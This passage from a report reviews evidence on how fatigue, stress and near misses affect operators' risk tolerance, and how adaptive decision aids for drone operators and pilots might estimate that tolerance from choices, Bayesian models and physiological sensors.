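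Researchers also disagree about whether poor attention is responsible. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, slower reactions accounted for part of the shift towards bad bets. *Sleep deprivation biases economic risk* (Bownds, 2011) quotes a study in which a sleepless night changed people's economic preferences by an amount unrelated to their loss of alertness. If that result is right, an operator could pass an alertness test and still weigh gains and losses differently from usual.

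Other experiments found no increase in risk taking, or a decrease. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, willingness to take risks for gains peaked around midday and fell after 29.5 hours awake. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 articles, describes one experiment in which people took more risks after several short nights but not after a single night without sleep. A single short night may have little effect. In *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*, teenagers who slept about six hours differed little in their risk choices from those who slept about nine.

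Evidence from real missions is harder to interpret. Gibbons and colleagues cite a survey of 679 soldiers deployed to Afghanistan in which too little sleep was associated with more accidents and mistakes. Tired soldiers could have more accidents because they accept more risk, or because they overlook dangers they would normally avoid.

### Time since the last break

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and changes their later decisions. A tired person may save effort by choosing the easiest option, which can be risky or cautious.

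For a nurse on a telephone helpline, the easy option is often to arrange for the caller to see another health professional that day. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity, the odds of this cautious choice rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. If the increase compounds, the odds after ten calls would be about 70% higher than just after the break. Time since the start of the shift made no detectable difference.

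A larger and stricter study in Sweden did not find this pattern. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their hypotheses and methods before they obtained records of 231,076 helpline calls. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift, who had worked for 6.5 hours on average, with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift and had worked for 0.6 hours on average. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so their patients should have been similar.

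Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to rate cases as more urgent and to fall back more often on their usual rating. Neither happened, and calls just before a break did not differ in these ways from calls just after one. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt and had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. Even so, their Swedish study deserves more weight than the Scottish one because it used a fairer comparison and left less room to choose an analysis that suited the data.

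Andersson and colleagues also showed why time of day is a poor measure of fatigue. In earlier data from the same helpline, they found a pattern over the day that looked like decision fatigue, but the mix of patients may also change from hour to hour. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 2 million visits to Israeli military doctors, has the same problem. Between the first and last hours of the working day, emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0% of visits, while the share ending in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%.

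Referring more patients suggests greater caution, but granting less sick leave does not. Gutman and colleagues suggest that tired doctors choose whatever suits the organisation. However, they did not adjust for differences between patients, and soldiers who feel too ill to work may come in early in the day.

A drone operator may find it easier to continue, since finishing a planned route requires no new decision, while turning back means choosing another path and explaining an unfinished search. Decision fatigue could therefore make a nurse more cautious and a drone operator less cautious, although the Swedish results give reason to doubt that the effect is large in either job.

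Fatigue could also keep an operator on the original plan by weakening other mental abilities. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, reviewed 93 studies of pilots and found that working memory and mental flexibility were the first to decline under strains such as fatigue and lack of oxygen. A pilot who cannot keep an alternative route in mind may stay on the original one without having become more willing to take risks.

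### Time pressure and stress

Time pressure can change a decision by leaving no time to gather information. Suppose the chance of a crash in the gorge is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, depending on the wind near the rock, for an average of 15%. With a minute to spare, the operator can hover and measure the wind. The best plan is to fly the pass if the risk is 5% and go home if it is 25%, whether the operator's threshold is 10% or 20%.

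Without that minute, the operator has to act on the average risk. An operator with a 10% threshold goes home even when the wind is light, while one with a 20% threshold makes the pass even when the true risk is 25%. The deadline makes the first more cautious and the second bolder, although neither has changed their risk tolerance. To test whether time pressure affects tolerance itself, researchers would have to give hurried and unhurried people the same information about the odds.

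A deadline can also change the stakes. If there is enough daylight for a second flight, turning back only delays the search, but at dusk it may end the search until morning. The approach of dusk therefore raises the threshold, as the news about the walker's phone did.

The effect of stress is hard to isolate because stress often comes with other changes. Xu and colleagues' students reported both more pressure and more sleepiness from the 15th hour onwards, so it is unclear which affected their bets. Gibbons and colleagues surveyed 245 students and found that the more anxious ones were somewhat less willing to do things that take everyday courage, such as raising a problem with a supervisor (correlation −0.24). There was no clear relation for heroic acts. This suggests that anxiety may make people more cautious, but the students described their general anxiety and imagined how they would act,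 which is very different from handling a sudden emergency.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that almost caused a loss. It can raise or lower the operator's perception of risk, because the operator can treat it as a warning or as proof that the drone can handle such situations.

With the same two possible risks, 5% in light wind and 25% in strong wind, a pass without trouble makes light wind a little more likely, and the operator's estimate for another pass should fall from 15% to about 14%. Suppose instead that a gust pushes the drone to within a metre of the rock before it recovers, and that this happens on 30% of passes in strong wind but only 5% in light wind. Strong wind is then six times as likely as light wind, and the estimate should rise to about 22%.

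An operator with a 20% threshold should therefore turn back after the near miss. An operator who counts it as a successful pass keeps their estimate near 14% and sends the drone out again. That operator underestimates the risk, so the aid should correct the estimate by pointing out how close the drone came to the rock. A tired operator might need this help more if the dulled response to losses in the sleep experiments extends to near misses.

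### Using elapsed time in an aid

The evidence does not support a single direction of change in risk tolerance for all operators, let alone a fixed amount per hour. If an aid raised its risk threshold a little every hour on the assumption that operators grow bolder, then four hours into a mission it would use the same threshold for an operator who has just rested, one who has been awake since the previous day and one who has become cautious after losing a drone.

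The experiments also don't show a designer how to set the amount. Many of them used small or imaginary sums, and a designer cannot convert the share of people who would bet $9 after a win into an acceptable chance of crashing a drone. The medical studies involved real consequences, but an urgent referral protects a patient with little downside for the nurse, whereas turning a drone back may mean leaving someone in the gorge.

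An aid can still use elapsed time for purposes that don't require guessing the operator's risk tolerance. After a long stretch without rest, it could suggest a break or make changes in the weather more noticeable. A record of recent events would be more informative than elapsed time. After a setback, for example, the aid could check whether the operator has started to treat going home as a failure. But operators can react differently to the same setback, so an aid meant to follow risk tolerance needs evidence from the operator it is advising.

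## Estimating risk tolerance from an operator's choices

An aid can record an operator's choices as evidence of their risk tolerance without interrupting the mission. If an operator keeps flying when the display shows a 15% chance of a crash, their risk threshold is probably above 15%. If the same operator turned back at 12% an hour earlier, the threshold has probably risen. Engineers have built programs that infer people's values from their choices since the 1970s, but they have mostly tested these programs on people whose risk tolerance was not known to change.

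### ADDAM and the naval reservists

In the mid-1970s Perceptronics, a Californian company, built an adaptive aid called ADDAM (Adaptive Dynamic Decision Aiding Mechanism) under a U.S. Navy contract. Davis, Weisbrod and colleagues tested it on a simulated surveillance task (*Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes*, 1975). An operator tracked a trawler and an iceberg as they moved around a patch of ocean divided into 25 squares. The operator could not see them and had to place sensors in the squares where they might be. A $7 sensor could identify any object and gave false alarms 5% of the time. A $1 sensor could only signal that something was there and gave false alarms 40% of the time. In each round the operator reported where the objects seemed to be, and the computer then printed the probability that each object would be in each square in the next round.

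ADDAM estimated how much the operator valued the information from each kind of sensor. It repeated four steps:

1. For each square, it calculated the expected utility of every option, which meant eight kinds of sensor or no sensor. It weighted its current estimates of how much the operator valued a positive or a negative reading by the chance of each, and subtracted the cost of the sensor.
2. It predicted that the operator would choose the option with the highest expected utility.
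3. It compared the prediction with the operator's actual choice.
4. If the prediction was wrong, it adjusted the estimated utilities to make the same error less likely. If the prediction was right, it left them alone.

Suppose ADDAM predicted the $7 sensor for a square with a moderate chance of containing the iceberg, and the operator placed a $1.25 iceberg sensor there instead. The correction would raise the value ADDAM assigns to the cheaper sensor's information relative to the expensive one's. After enough corrections, ADDAM would predict the cheaper sensor in similar squares.

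Programs of this type usually stop training once they make good predictions. ADDAM kept training, so if the operator's priorities changed, the program would start to make errors, and the corrections would move its estimates towards the new priorities. An interview before the mission cannot track such changes, because its answers stay fixed. The operator also didn't have to answer any questions, or even know that the program was estimating anything.

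The estimates settled fairly quickly. Davis and colleagues report that in a typical case, most of the adjustment for one type of sensor took five rounds, or 15 to 20 choices, because operators placed that sensor three or four times a round. Across all the sensors, the adjustments shrank over about the first 30 rounds. That is fast for a task with dozens of small decisions, but a drone operator may have to decide whether to abandon a search only a few times in a mission.

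Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues (1974) described an earlier experiment with nine students in a report also called *Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes*. ADDAM correctly predicted at least 95% of the choices made by students who received no advice. The researchers also asked the students at what probability of finding the iceberg they would have no preference between two of the sensors. The students' answers correlated at 0.82 with the values inferred from their choices. This is encouraging for estimating risk thresholds, because a risk threshold is also a probability at which a person has no preference between two options. But nine people are too few to show how large the errors would usually be.

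For the 1975 experiment, Davis and colleagues recruited 12 men from nearby Naval Reserve units. Each man had three 90-minute training sessions, during which ADDAM estimated his utilities. In a fourth session, six men received recommendations based on their own estimated utilities, and the other six worked without advice. The aided men knew that their behaviour had shaped the recommendations, and they could accept, reject or change each one.

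| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator's deviation from maximum expected utility | 33, 127, 306, 607, 1,013, 5,397 | 1, 12, 18, 48, 65, 109 |
| Average deviation | 1,247 | 42 |
| Average number of reports filed | 47 | 61 |

One unaided operator's score of 5,397 accounts for much of the gap in the averages. Without it, the unaided average falls to 417, still about ten times the aided average. However, the best unaided operator scored 33, better than half of the aided group.

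These scores measure consistency. Davis and colleagues calculated them by subtracting the expected utility of the option the operator chose from that of the recommended option, using the operator's own estimated utilities for both. An operator who accepted every recommendation would get a perfect score of zero, even if the recommendations were poor. An unaided operator who noticed something useful that the program had missed would get a worse score for acting on it. The performance measures did not include how accurately the operators located the trawler and the iceberg, so the experiment does not show that the aid improved task outcomes.

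The increase in reports is easier to interpret, although part of it came from an on-screen checklist of recommended sensors, which saved the operator from typing in each one.

The experiment also did not test whether ADDAM could follow a change in risk tolerance. All 12 men learned the same guidelines, which told them which sensor to use when the probability of finding an object was low, medium or high. They could decide for themselves what counted as low or high, but the guidelines stayed the same between sessions, and the researchers did not change the men's attitudes or the value of the task. Weisbrod and colleagues had left two questions for later research: how well the program would respond to a change of strategy, and how large the change would have to be. The continuous corrections are a reason to expect ADDAM to adapt eventually, but neither experiment measured how long that would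 take.

Another difficulty is that an aid's advice can influence the choices it uses to infer the operator's values. Suppose an aid wrongly estimates that a drone operator will accept up to a 20% chance of a crash, and it recommends a pass with a 15% chance. The operator would have turned back without the advice, but trusts the aid and flies. If the aid counts this as a correct prediction, its mistake becomes harder to discover. An aid could reduce this problem by giving less weight to choices that followed its advice, or by sometimes recording the operator's choice before showing a recommendation.

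### The Hurwicz method

ADDAM estimated what sensor readings were worth to an operator but had no separate number for the operator's attitude to risk. Vilisov (2017), in *Risk Proneness Estimation Method Developed in Relation to the Decision Taker*, proposed a method that produces one. The method is meant for operators who control robots at sites such as a chemical accident, where they can send in a robot immediately or spend time finding out more.

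The method uses the Hurwicz criterion, a rule for choosing between options when their probabilities are unknown. The rule scores an option by its worst and best possible results:

score = λ × worst result + (1 − λ) × best result

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 describes an extremely cautious operator, for whom only the worst result counts, and a value of 0 describes an extremely optimistic one, for whom only the best result counts. Vilisov reverses the usual calculation by working out which values of λ would explain the operator's choices.

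In Vilisov's example, the operator gets a first impression that a site needs a small, medium or large amount of work, then either sends the robot or holds it back. Holding it back earns 4 points. Sending it earns 1 to 4 points if the job looked small, 3 to 8 if medium, and 0 to 10 if large, depending on what the robot finds.

There are eight possible strategies, because the operator can send the robot or hold it back after each of the three first impressions. Only three strategies matter, since none of the others ever scores higher than the best of these:

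| Strategy | Worst result | Best result | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send the robot | 4 | 4 | 4 | λ is above 0.8 |
| Send it only to jobs that look medium | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5λ | λ is between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Send it only to jobs that look large | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10λ | λ is below 0.4 |

Vilisov simulated an operator with λ set to 0.7. In a sample of 15 decisions, this operator sent the robot only to jobs that looked medium. From that strategy, Vilisov inferred that λ was in the range 0.5 to 0.7. The strategy fits any λ between 0.4 and 0.8, but Vilisov's range is narrower because he tried only values 0.1 apart. An operator could therefore go from fairly optimistic to fairly cautious, say from 0.45 to 0.75, without changing any choices, and a method that infers λ from choices would not detect the change.

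The simulation is also an easy test because Vilisov generated the choices with the same rule he then used to interpret them. Real operators may not choose by weighing the best result against the worst.

A more serious problem for a decision aid is that the Hurwicz criterion does not use probabilities. In the gorge example, going home is worth 0, finishing the search is worth 1 and losing the drone is worth −9. The score for making the pass is (1 − λ) − 9λ, or 1 − 10λ. Under the criterion, an operator with λ below 0.1 should make the pass and one with λ above 0.1 should go home, whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 50%.

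Suppose an operator with a constant risk threshold of 10% flies when the risk is 5% and turns back when rising wind increases it to 15%. The operator is responding only to the wind, but the Hurwicz method puts λ below 0.1 for the first choice and above 0.1 for the second, which wrongly implies that the operator became more pessimistic. An aid that has a usable estimate of the risk should include it in the calculation.

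### Predicting pilots in general

The Convective Weather Avoidance Model does take the conditions into account. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built it for NASA from the behaviour of real pilots. The model produces the maps of likely storm avoidance that Lin and Balakrishnan used in their study of flights to Chicago.

To build the model, researchers compared pilots' planned routes with the routes they flew. According to Matthews and DeLaura's *Assessment and Interpretation of En Route Weather Avoidance Fields* (2010), a flight usually counted as a deviation if it went more than about 20 km off its planned route for at least two minutes. For each storm encounter, the researchers recorded the aircraft's height relative to the storm top and how much of the surrounding area had heavy rain, then calculated the share of pilots who had deviated under each combination of conditions. When the model receives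 new weather data, it looks up the matching share and puts it on the map. A value of 70% means that about seven in ten pilots would be expected to avoid that spot.

In *An Exploratory Study of Modeling Enroute Pilot Convective Storm Flight Deviation Behavior*, DeLaura and Evans (2006) used several combinations of weather measurements to predict whether pilots would avoid storms. Their models misclassified 19% to 26% of encounters. Many pilots flew through weather that the models predicted they would avoid. DeLaura and Evans suggest that these pilots may have tolerated more risk than others, but also that they may have seen something missing from the radar data, such as whether a storm was growing or dying.

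Matthews and DeLaura later checked the model on a larger set of flights, counting any value of 70% or more as a prediction that the pilot would deviate. Of 1,312 such predictions, 998 were right. The model missed another 566 deviations. They examined the errors and found causes that had little to do with boldness. Some pilots had flown through widespread but gentle rain, which looks worse on radar than it is. Others had avoided the flat cloud that spreads from the top of a thunderstorm, which is often turbulent but barely shows up on the rain map.

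A pilot's choice can be a misleading measure of risk tolerance. On 1 June 2006, two aircraft met the same severe storm at similar heights. One pilot's planned route ran along the length of the storm, and that pilot took a detour that added less than a minute and avoided several minutes of possible turbulence. The other pilot was climbing away from Chicago on a route across the storm's narrow side. Going around would have taken much longer, so that pilot flew through, turning slightly away from the tallest clouds. Both pilots could have had the same attitude to turbulence and delay, even though the second pilot's choice seems bolder on its own.

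The surrounding airspace has a similar effect. Campbell, Matthews and DeLaura (2012) found in *Air Traffic Decision Analysis During Convective Weather Events in Arrival Airspace* that aircraft arriving in New York flew through heavy weather, while aircraft arriving in Chicago turned away from much weaker storms. They think this is because the crowded routes around New York leave pilots less room to turn. An aid that learned what pilots accept in New York and then advised pilots in Chicago might mistake a lack of alternatives for a preference for risk.

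The model has improved since then, and U.S. air traffic systems now use it. *Assessment of the Convective Weather Avoidance Model Upgrade* (Peevey, Layne and colleagues, 2024) compared the original version with a newer one based on a neural network, for flights in the summer of 2019. Both versions scored above 0.9 overall at separating areas pilots avoided from those they did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new version was better calibrated at the highest altitudes.

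A model calibrated to operators' behaviour predicts what they will do, not how dangerous it will be. According to the FAA's *Translation Products* (2025), air traffic controllers have to predict how pilots will respond to thunderstorms to keep aircraft safely apart. Traffic managers can use a model of those responses to estimate how many aircraft a route will carry during a storm, whether or not the pilots' decisions are wise.

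A prediction of what an operator will do can be harmful if an aid presents it as advice. Near Dallas, pilots flew through heavy weather in 90% of the encounters close to the airport. A model trained on those flights would correctly predict that the next pilot will probably continue. If a cockpit display recommended continuing on that basis, it would encourage pilots to ignore the wind shear that Rhoda and Pawlak warned about. Pilots who followed the recommendation would also add to the evidence that pilots fly through such storms.

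ADDAM has the same weakness for a single operator. It recommends what the operator's past choices imply, so it can help an inconsistent operator but will repeat the mistakes of a consistently wrong one. An aid could avoid this by using past choices only to estimate the operator's risk threshold, and by estimating the actual risk from the wind, the terrain and the state of the aircraft.

An aid also cannot infer one pilot's risk threshold from predictions about pilots in general. If half of all pilots avoid a certain kind of storm, every pilot may be undecided, or half may always avoid it while the other half never do. An aid that adapts to an operator needs to learn from that operator's own choices, preferably from only a few.

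### Updating an estimate after each choice

Researchers in machine learning call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Economists have a similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both and show that they often rely on the same formula for how people choose. The formula assumes that people usually pick the option that is better for them, but that their choices look partly random to an observer, who does not know everything that affects them. For a choice between continuing and turning back, it is

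P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function, D is how much better continuing is for the operator than turning back, and σ (sigma) is the amount of randomness.

At the gorge, the pass is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L more than going home. This equals (G + L) × (t − p), where t is the risk threshold G/(G + L). Writing k for (G + L)/σ gives

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(p − t))).

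When the risk equals the threshold, the operator is equally likely to continue or turn back. A higher k means the operator chooses more consistently. At k = 40 and a 15% risk, an operator with a 20% threshold continues 88% of the time, and one with a 10% threshold continues 12% of the time. At k = 10, these figures are 62% and 38%, so a single choice is much weaker evidence of the operator's threshold.

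An aid can use this formula with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the aid allows for only two thresholds, 10% and 20%, and starts with a 10% probability that the operator has the higher one, or odds of 1 to 9. The operator then continues at a displayed risk of 15%. At k = 40, an operator with the 20% threshold is about 7.4 times (0.88/0.12) as likely to make this choice as one with the 10% threshold, so the odds become 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45%. A second choice to continue at the same risk multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 86%.

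| Choices to continue at a 15% risk | Probability of a 20% threshold if k = 40 | Probability of a 20% threshold if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 15% |
| 2 | 86% | 23% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 58% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

At k = 10, each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and the probability does not pass 90% until the ninth choice. The aid's estimate therefore depends heavily on the designer's assumption about the operator's consistency, as well as on the choices. If the designer sets k to 40 but the operator's true value is 10, the aid will put the probability of a change at 86% after two choices, when it should be 23%. A tired operator might well choose less consistently, so an aid that keeps the same k throughout a long mission could become overconfident towards the end.

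Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly used Bayes' rule to estimate investors' attitudes to risk. Their program starts with a list of possible attitudes, each equally likely. It repeatedly asks the investor to choose between two investments, updates the probabilities after each answer, and uses the answers so far to select the next question. The method allows for investors who sometimes choose against their own preferences because they are tired, unsure of what they want or close to indifferent. Liu, Liu and Wei prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate approaches the investor's true attitude almost exponentially fast as the number of questions grows, and their numerical experiments support this result.

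Liu and colleagues' program can choose informative questions, but a drone operator faces whatever risks arise during the mission. Most of these may be too low to show whether the operator is cautious or bold. At k = 40 and a displayed risk of 2%, operators with either threshold would nearly always continue. Ten choices to continue at that risk would raise the probability that the operator has the higher threshold only from 10% to 14%, far less than a single choice to continue at 15% would. A long, uneventful flight therefore gives the aid little information about the operator's risk threshold, even if the operator makes many choices.

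Liu and colleagues' method also assumes that the investor's attitude stays the same. If an operator's threshold changes, choices made before the change can bias the estimate. Suppose the operator turns back at a 15% risk five times early in a mission, then becomes more tolerant of risk and continues the next two times. With k = 40, each choice to continue cancels one earlier choice to turn back. The calculation gives only a 0.03% probability that the operator now has the higher threshold, because it assumes that all seven choices came from the same threshold.

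A designer can correct this by allowing for a small chance that the threshold changes between decisions. If this chance is 5% in either direction, the same seven choices give a 78% probability of the higher threshold. However, the estimate also reacts more strongly to mistakes. After the five early choices to turn back, a single choice to continue raises the probability from under 1% to 31%, even if the operator misread the display. ADDAM's continuous corrections have the same tradeoff, since larger ones would follow a real change sooner but also follow more of the operator's mistakes.

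Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, safety, scenery and other features of a route, and then improved the service's recommended routes. This shows that inferring preferences from people's choices can produce useful advice. But the project combined the choices of a huge number of people, while an adaptive aid may have to detect a change in one person from two or three decisions.

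### The same choices with an unchanged threshold

Even with plenty of choices from a perfectly consistent operator, an aid could draw the wrong conclusion, because the calculation so far assumes that the operator believes the displayed risk. Suppose the operator's threshold is still 10%, but the operator thinks the wind has eased and puts the chance of a crash at 5% instead of the displayed 15%. The choice then depends on the difference between 5% and 10%. For an operator who believes the display and has a 20% threshold, it depends on the difference between 15% and 20%. Both differences are −5 percentage points, so the formula gives the same probability of continuing:

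1 / (1 + exp(k(0.05 − 0.10))) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(0.15 − 0.20))).

At k = 40, both operators continue 88% of the time, and their rates are also equal at every other value of k. After two choices to continue, the aid would report an 86% probability that the operator has the higher threshold. More choices like these would raise that probability further, even though the conclusion is false.

Observing an operator's choices at several levels of risk does not always distinguish a higher risk threshold from a belief that the risk is lower than displayed. If the operator always believes the risk is 10 percentage points lower than displayed, a threshold 10 points higher would produce the same choices at every level. If the operator instead believes the risk is a third of the displayed figure and has a 10% threshold, the formula contains k(p/3 − 0.10), which equals (k/3)(p − 0.30). These choices are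 identical to those of an operator who believes the display, has a 30% threshold and is less consistent. The aid could tell the two apart only if the operator's consistency were already known.

Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. Researchers can reduce this problem by assuming, for example, that people judge the odds accurately. That assumption is doubtful in aviation, since some pilots in the experiments by Wiegmann and colleagues and by Knecht and Frazier seem to have misjudged the danger.

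A change in the stakes, such as the news about the walker's phone, can produce the same choices as a rise in risk tolerance. If the aid receives the news too, it can update the value of the search and will predict that the operator will continue. If the operator heard the news by radio and nobody entered it into the aid, the aid will wrongly raise its estimate of the operator's risk tolerance.

These errors matter because the aid bases its advice on the estimate. An aid that raised its own threshold to 20% would recommend the pass at a 15% risk. This would confirm the decision of an operator who wrongly believes the risk is 5% and would probably turn back after learning the true figure. At k = 40, an operator with a 10% threshold who accepted the 15% risk estimate would turn back 88% of the time.

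Before changing its threshold, the aid could therefore draw the operator's attention to the 15% estimate and the reasons for it, such as a recent gust near the rock. An operator who then turns back had probably underestimated the risk. One who continues may be more tolerant of risk, distrust the estimate, or have information about the search that the aid lacks. To distinguish these cases, the aid needs evidence besides the choice, such as the operator's own estimate of the risk or, less directly, physiological measurements.

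## What sensors and direct questions can reveal

Sensors can collect evidence about an operator without interrupting the mission. An eye tracker records gaze and pupil size, chest electrodes record the heartbeat, and scalp electrodes record brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A signal could reveal a change in risk tolerance only if it varied with the risk a person accepts while the odds and the stakes stay the same. The closest tests come from gambling experiments. Sensor studies of pilots and drone commanders have measured workload or attention instead.

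### Body signals and bets

In *Psychophysiological arousal and inter‐ and intraindividual differences in risk‐sensitive decision making*, Studer, Scheibehenne and Clark (2016) recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, while 68 students bet on a roulette wheel. The wheel showed a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of winning, and in half of the rounds students chose a stake of 10, 50 or 90 points. Each student made this choice 15 times at each of the odds, so the researchers could check whether a stronger bodily response went with an unusually large or small bet.

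The students' skin conductance responses explained only a small part of the variation in each student's bets. Since the odds and possible stakes were the same, some of that variation could be a change in risk tolerance in the strict sense, though some could also be boredom or carelessness. The signal would be harder to use in an aid than it was in the study. The researchers compared each response with the student's own average for the whole session, and that average would not be available halfway through a mission. They also measured skin conductance for up to seven seconds after the wheel appeared, so when a student bet quickly, part of the response may have come after the bet.

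Brooks and Sokol-Hessner (2024), in *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice*, gave 62 people up to 240 choices between a sure sum and an even chance of roughly double or nothing. People gambled less after a large payout and more when their total earnings were higher than they could have expected by that point. Skin conductance rose with total earnings, but it did not help predict the next choice once the researchers had accounted for earlier outcomes and earnings. This sensor might therefore add little to an aid that already logs a mission's successes and setbacks. For many people it would provide little or no useful information, because 15 of the 62 rarely showed a measurable response to outcomes, and 35 rarely showed one while deciding.

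Activity recorded inside the brain is modestly linked to risky choices. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) reports on 25 people with electrodes in a small structure deep in the brain. Slow brain waves there were weaker on average when people decided to bet than when they declined, although only 15 of the 25 showed this pattern. Scalp EEG, the only one of the two recordings an operator could get from a headset, showed no significant difference at the moment of decision.

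### Different states with similar signals

An aid could use sensors to detect fatigue or stress and infer risk tolerance from it. That inference is unreliable because fatigue makes some people bolder and others more cautious. Detecting fatigue or stress is also difficult because different states can produce the same signs. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found smaller pupils and more frequent blinking in people who were tired, drowsy, working hard or daydreaming.

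*Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review by Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a test of these signals by Reuten, Bruin and colleagues, in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots flew a simulated mission. The pilots reported different amounts of mental effort in different parts of the mission, but EEG, heart rate and skin conductance did not consistently distinguish between those parts. The sensor measures explained only 2.2% of the variance in the pilots' ratings (a correlation of about 0.15). Chan and colleagues caution that the parts of the mission may have been too similar for the sensors to separate.

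Sensors did better when the levels of difficulty were further apart. In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026), 14 airline pilots held their altitude in a simulator while setting headings they heard over the radio. They entered each heading immediately in the easiest condition, and the one from three commands earlier in the hardest. Brain and heart measures distinguished between levels of difficulty, though some worked better at low workload and others at high.

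Hamann and colleagues got that result under favourable conditions. They averaged most signals over five-minute blocks and excluded two volunteers who arrived sleepy. A drone operator deciding whether to make one last pass may have only seconds, and may be both sleepy and busy.

Rivas-Vidal and colleagues tried to separate fatigue from drowsiness. Most of their volunteers were police officers, firefighters or soldiers. Forty completed easy and hard versions of three computer tasks, and 27 completed the tasks before bed and again after about two hours of sleep. Harder tasks increased reported fatigue and reduced drowsiness. Short sleep made people drowsier in every task but did not significantly change their fatigue scores.

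This suggests that people's answers can distinguish the effects of a hard task from those of short sleep, but it does not show that sensors can. The researchers recorded brain activity, heart activity and gaze but analysed only the questionnaires and task performance. Their fatigue score combined questions about workload and sleepiness, so it depended on both. In a simulation of several cockpit jobs, workload ratings fell after the short sleep while drowsiness ratings rose. These changes may have cancelled out in the fatigue score, which would explain why it hardly changed.

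The volunteers were drowsy after two hours of sleep, but they handled 90% of radio messages correctly, up from 80% before bed, probably because they had practised. An aid that monitored only their performance would not have detected the drowsiness.

### A tired pilot on approach

An aid that could reliably detect fatigue would still have to decide how to respond. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, proposes a six-layer system that handles that decision separately. At each stage, the evidence must pass a check before the system can use it to support a stronger claim or a larger intervention.

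Vogl illustrates the system with a hypothetical pilot hand-flying a simulated approach. The aircraft is about to line up with the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway centreline. The system monitors the risk that the aircraft will drift too far sideways in the 30 seconds around that moment. Suppose the pilot is tired, which the system cannot detect directly.

| Layer | What it does | What happens on the approach |
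|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensing | Collects data about the pilot, task and aircraft | Records brain activity, heartbeat, gaze, control movements, radio replies and flight path |
| 2. Signal quality | Removes or flags unreliable data | Drops EEG data spoiled by head movement and continues with a smaller set of signals that designers have already validated |
| 3. Baseline and context | Compares the data with what is normal for this pilot and task | Finds a stronger bodily response than usual, but one that fits the demands of an approach |
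| 4. State inference | Checks whether the evidence supports a label such as "fatigued" | Gives no label, because the signals fit several explanations |
| 5. Forecasting | Estimates the risk of a specific event | Forecasts a low risk of sideways drift |
| 6. Policy | Selects an authorised response, which can be to do nothing | Changes nothing |

As the aircraft nears the localizer, the pilot looks at a smaller part of the display and answers the radio more slowly, and the aircraft starts to drift sideways. Fatigue could cause all of this, but so could a heavy workload or the effort of keeping performance up. The system predicts that the risk of drift will exceed the limit without labeling the pilot as tired. It goes directly from the third layer to the fifth, which Vogl allows if designers have separately validated the forecast.

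The system responds by delaying a routine reminder on the pilot's electronic flight bag, a device that holds flight documents. It doesn't change the flight controls or critical alerts, because a forecast of drift does not show that changing them would help. The reminder appears once the aircraft steadies. The delay may not have helped, since the pilot might have recovered anyway.

The example separates three questions that designers can easily confuse: what caused the change in the pilot, whether it will lead to harm, and whether an intervention would reduce that harm. Vogl cites an experiment by Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013) in which a system shifted tasks between people and automation. Heart-rate triggers caused more shifts than performance triggers, but the benefits varied by task, so shifting tasks more often was not necessarily better. Vogl proposes the six-layer system but has not tested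 it.

An aid that follows risk tolerance could not skip the fourth layer, as Vogl's example does for lack of evidence, because it has to infer something about the pilot's mind to match its threshold to the pilot's. Designers can check a forecast of sideways drift against the flight path, whatever caused the drift, but they cannot tell from later events in the flight log how much risk the pilot was willing to accept.

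Vogl also warns that if a system keeps updating its baseline, it can count a gradual decline as normal. An aid that kept resetting an operator's usual risk threshold in this way could miss a slow rise in that threshold over several hours.

### Adapting to missed information

The eye-tracking aid for drone mission commanders avoided most of these problems because it adapted to an observable event, a missed change on the display, and did not need to infer whether the commander was tired, stressed or bold. Jei and colleagues scored each mission out of 100, with 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for completion time and 15 for reporting strikes that came too late to protect the convoy.

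The overall improvement in scores depended on the order of the missions. Commanders who began without the aid did much better on their second mission, when they had it. Those who began with the aid scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may benefit more from the aid after some practice. A simpler explanation is that practice and the aid helped by similar amounts. The first group would then have gained from both on their second mission, while practice would have made up for the second group's loss of the aid.

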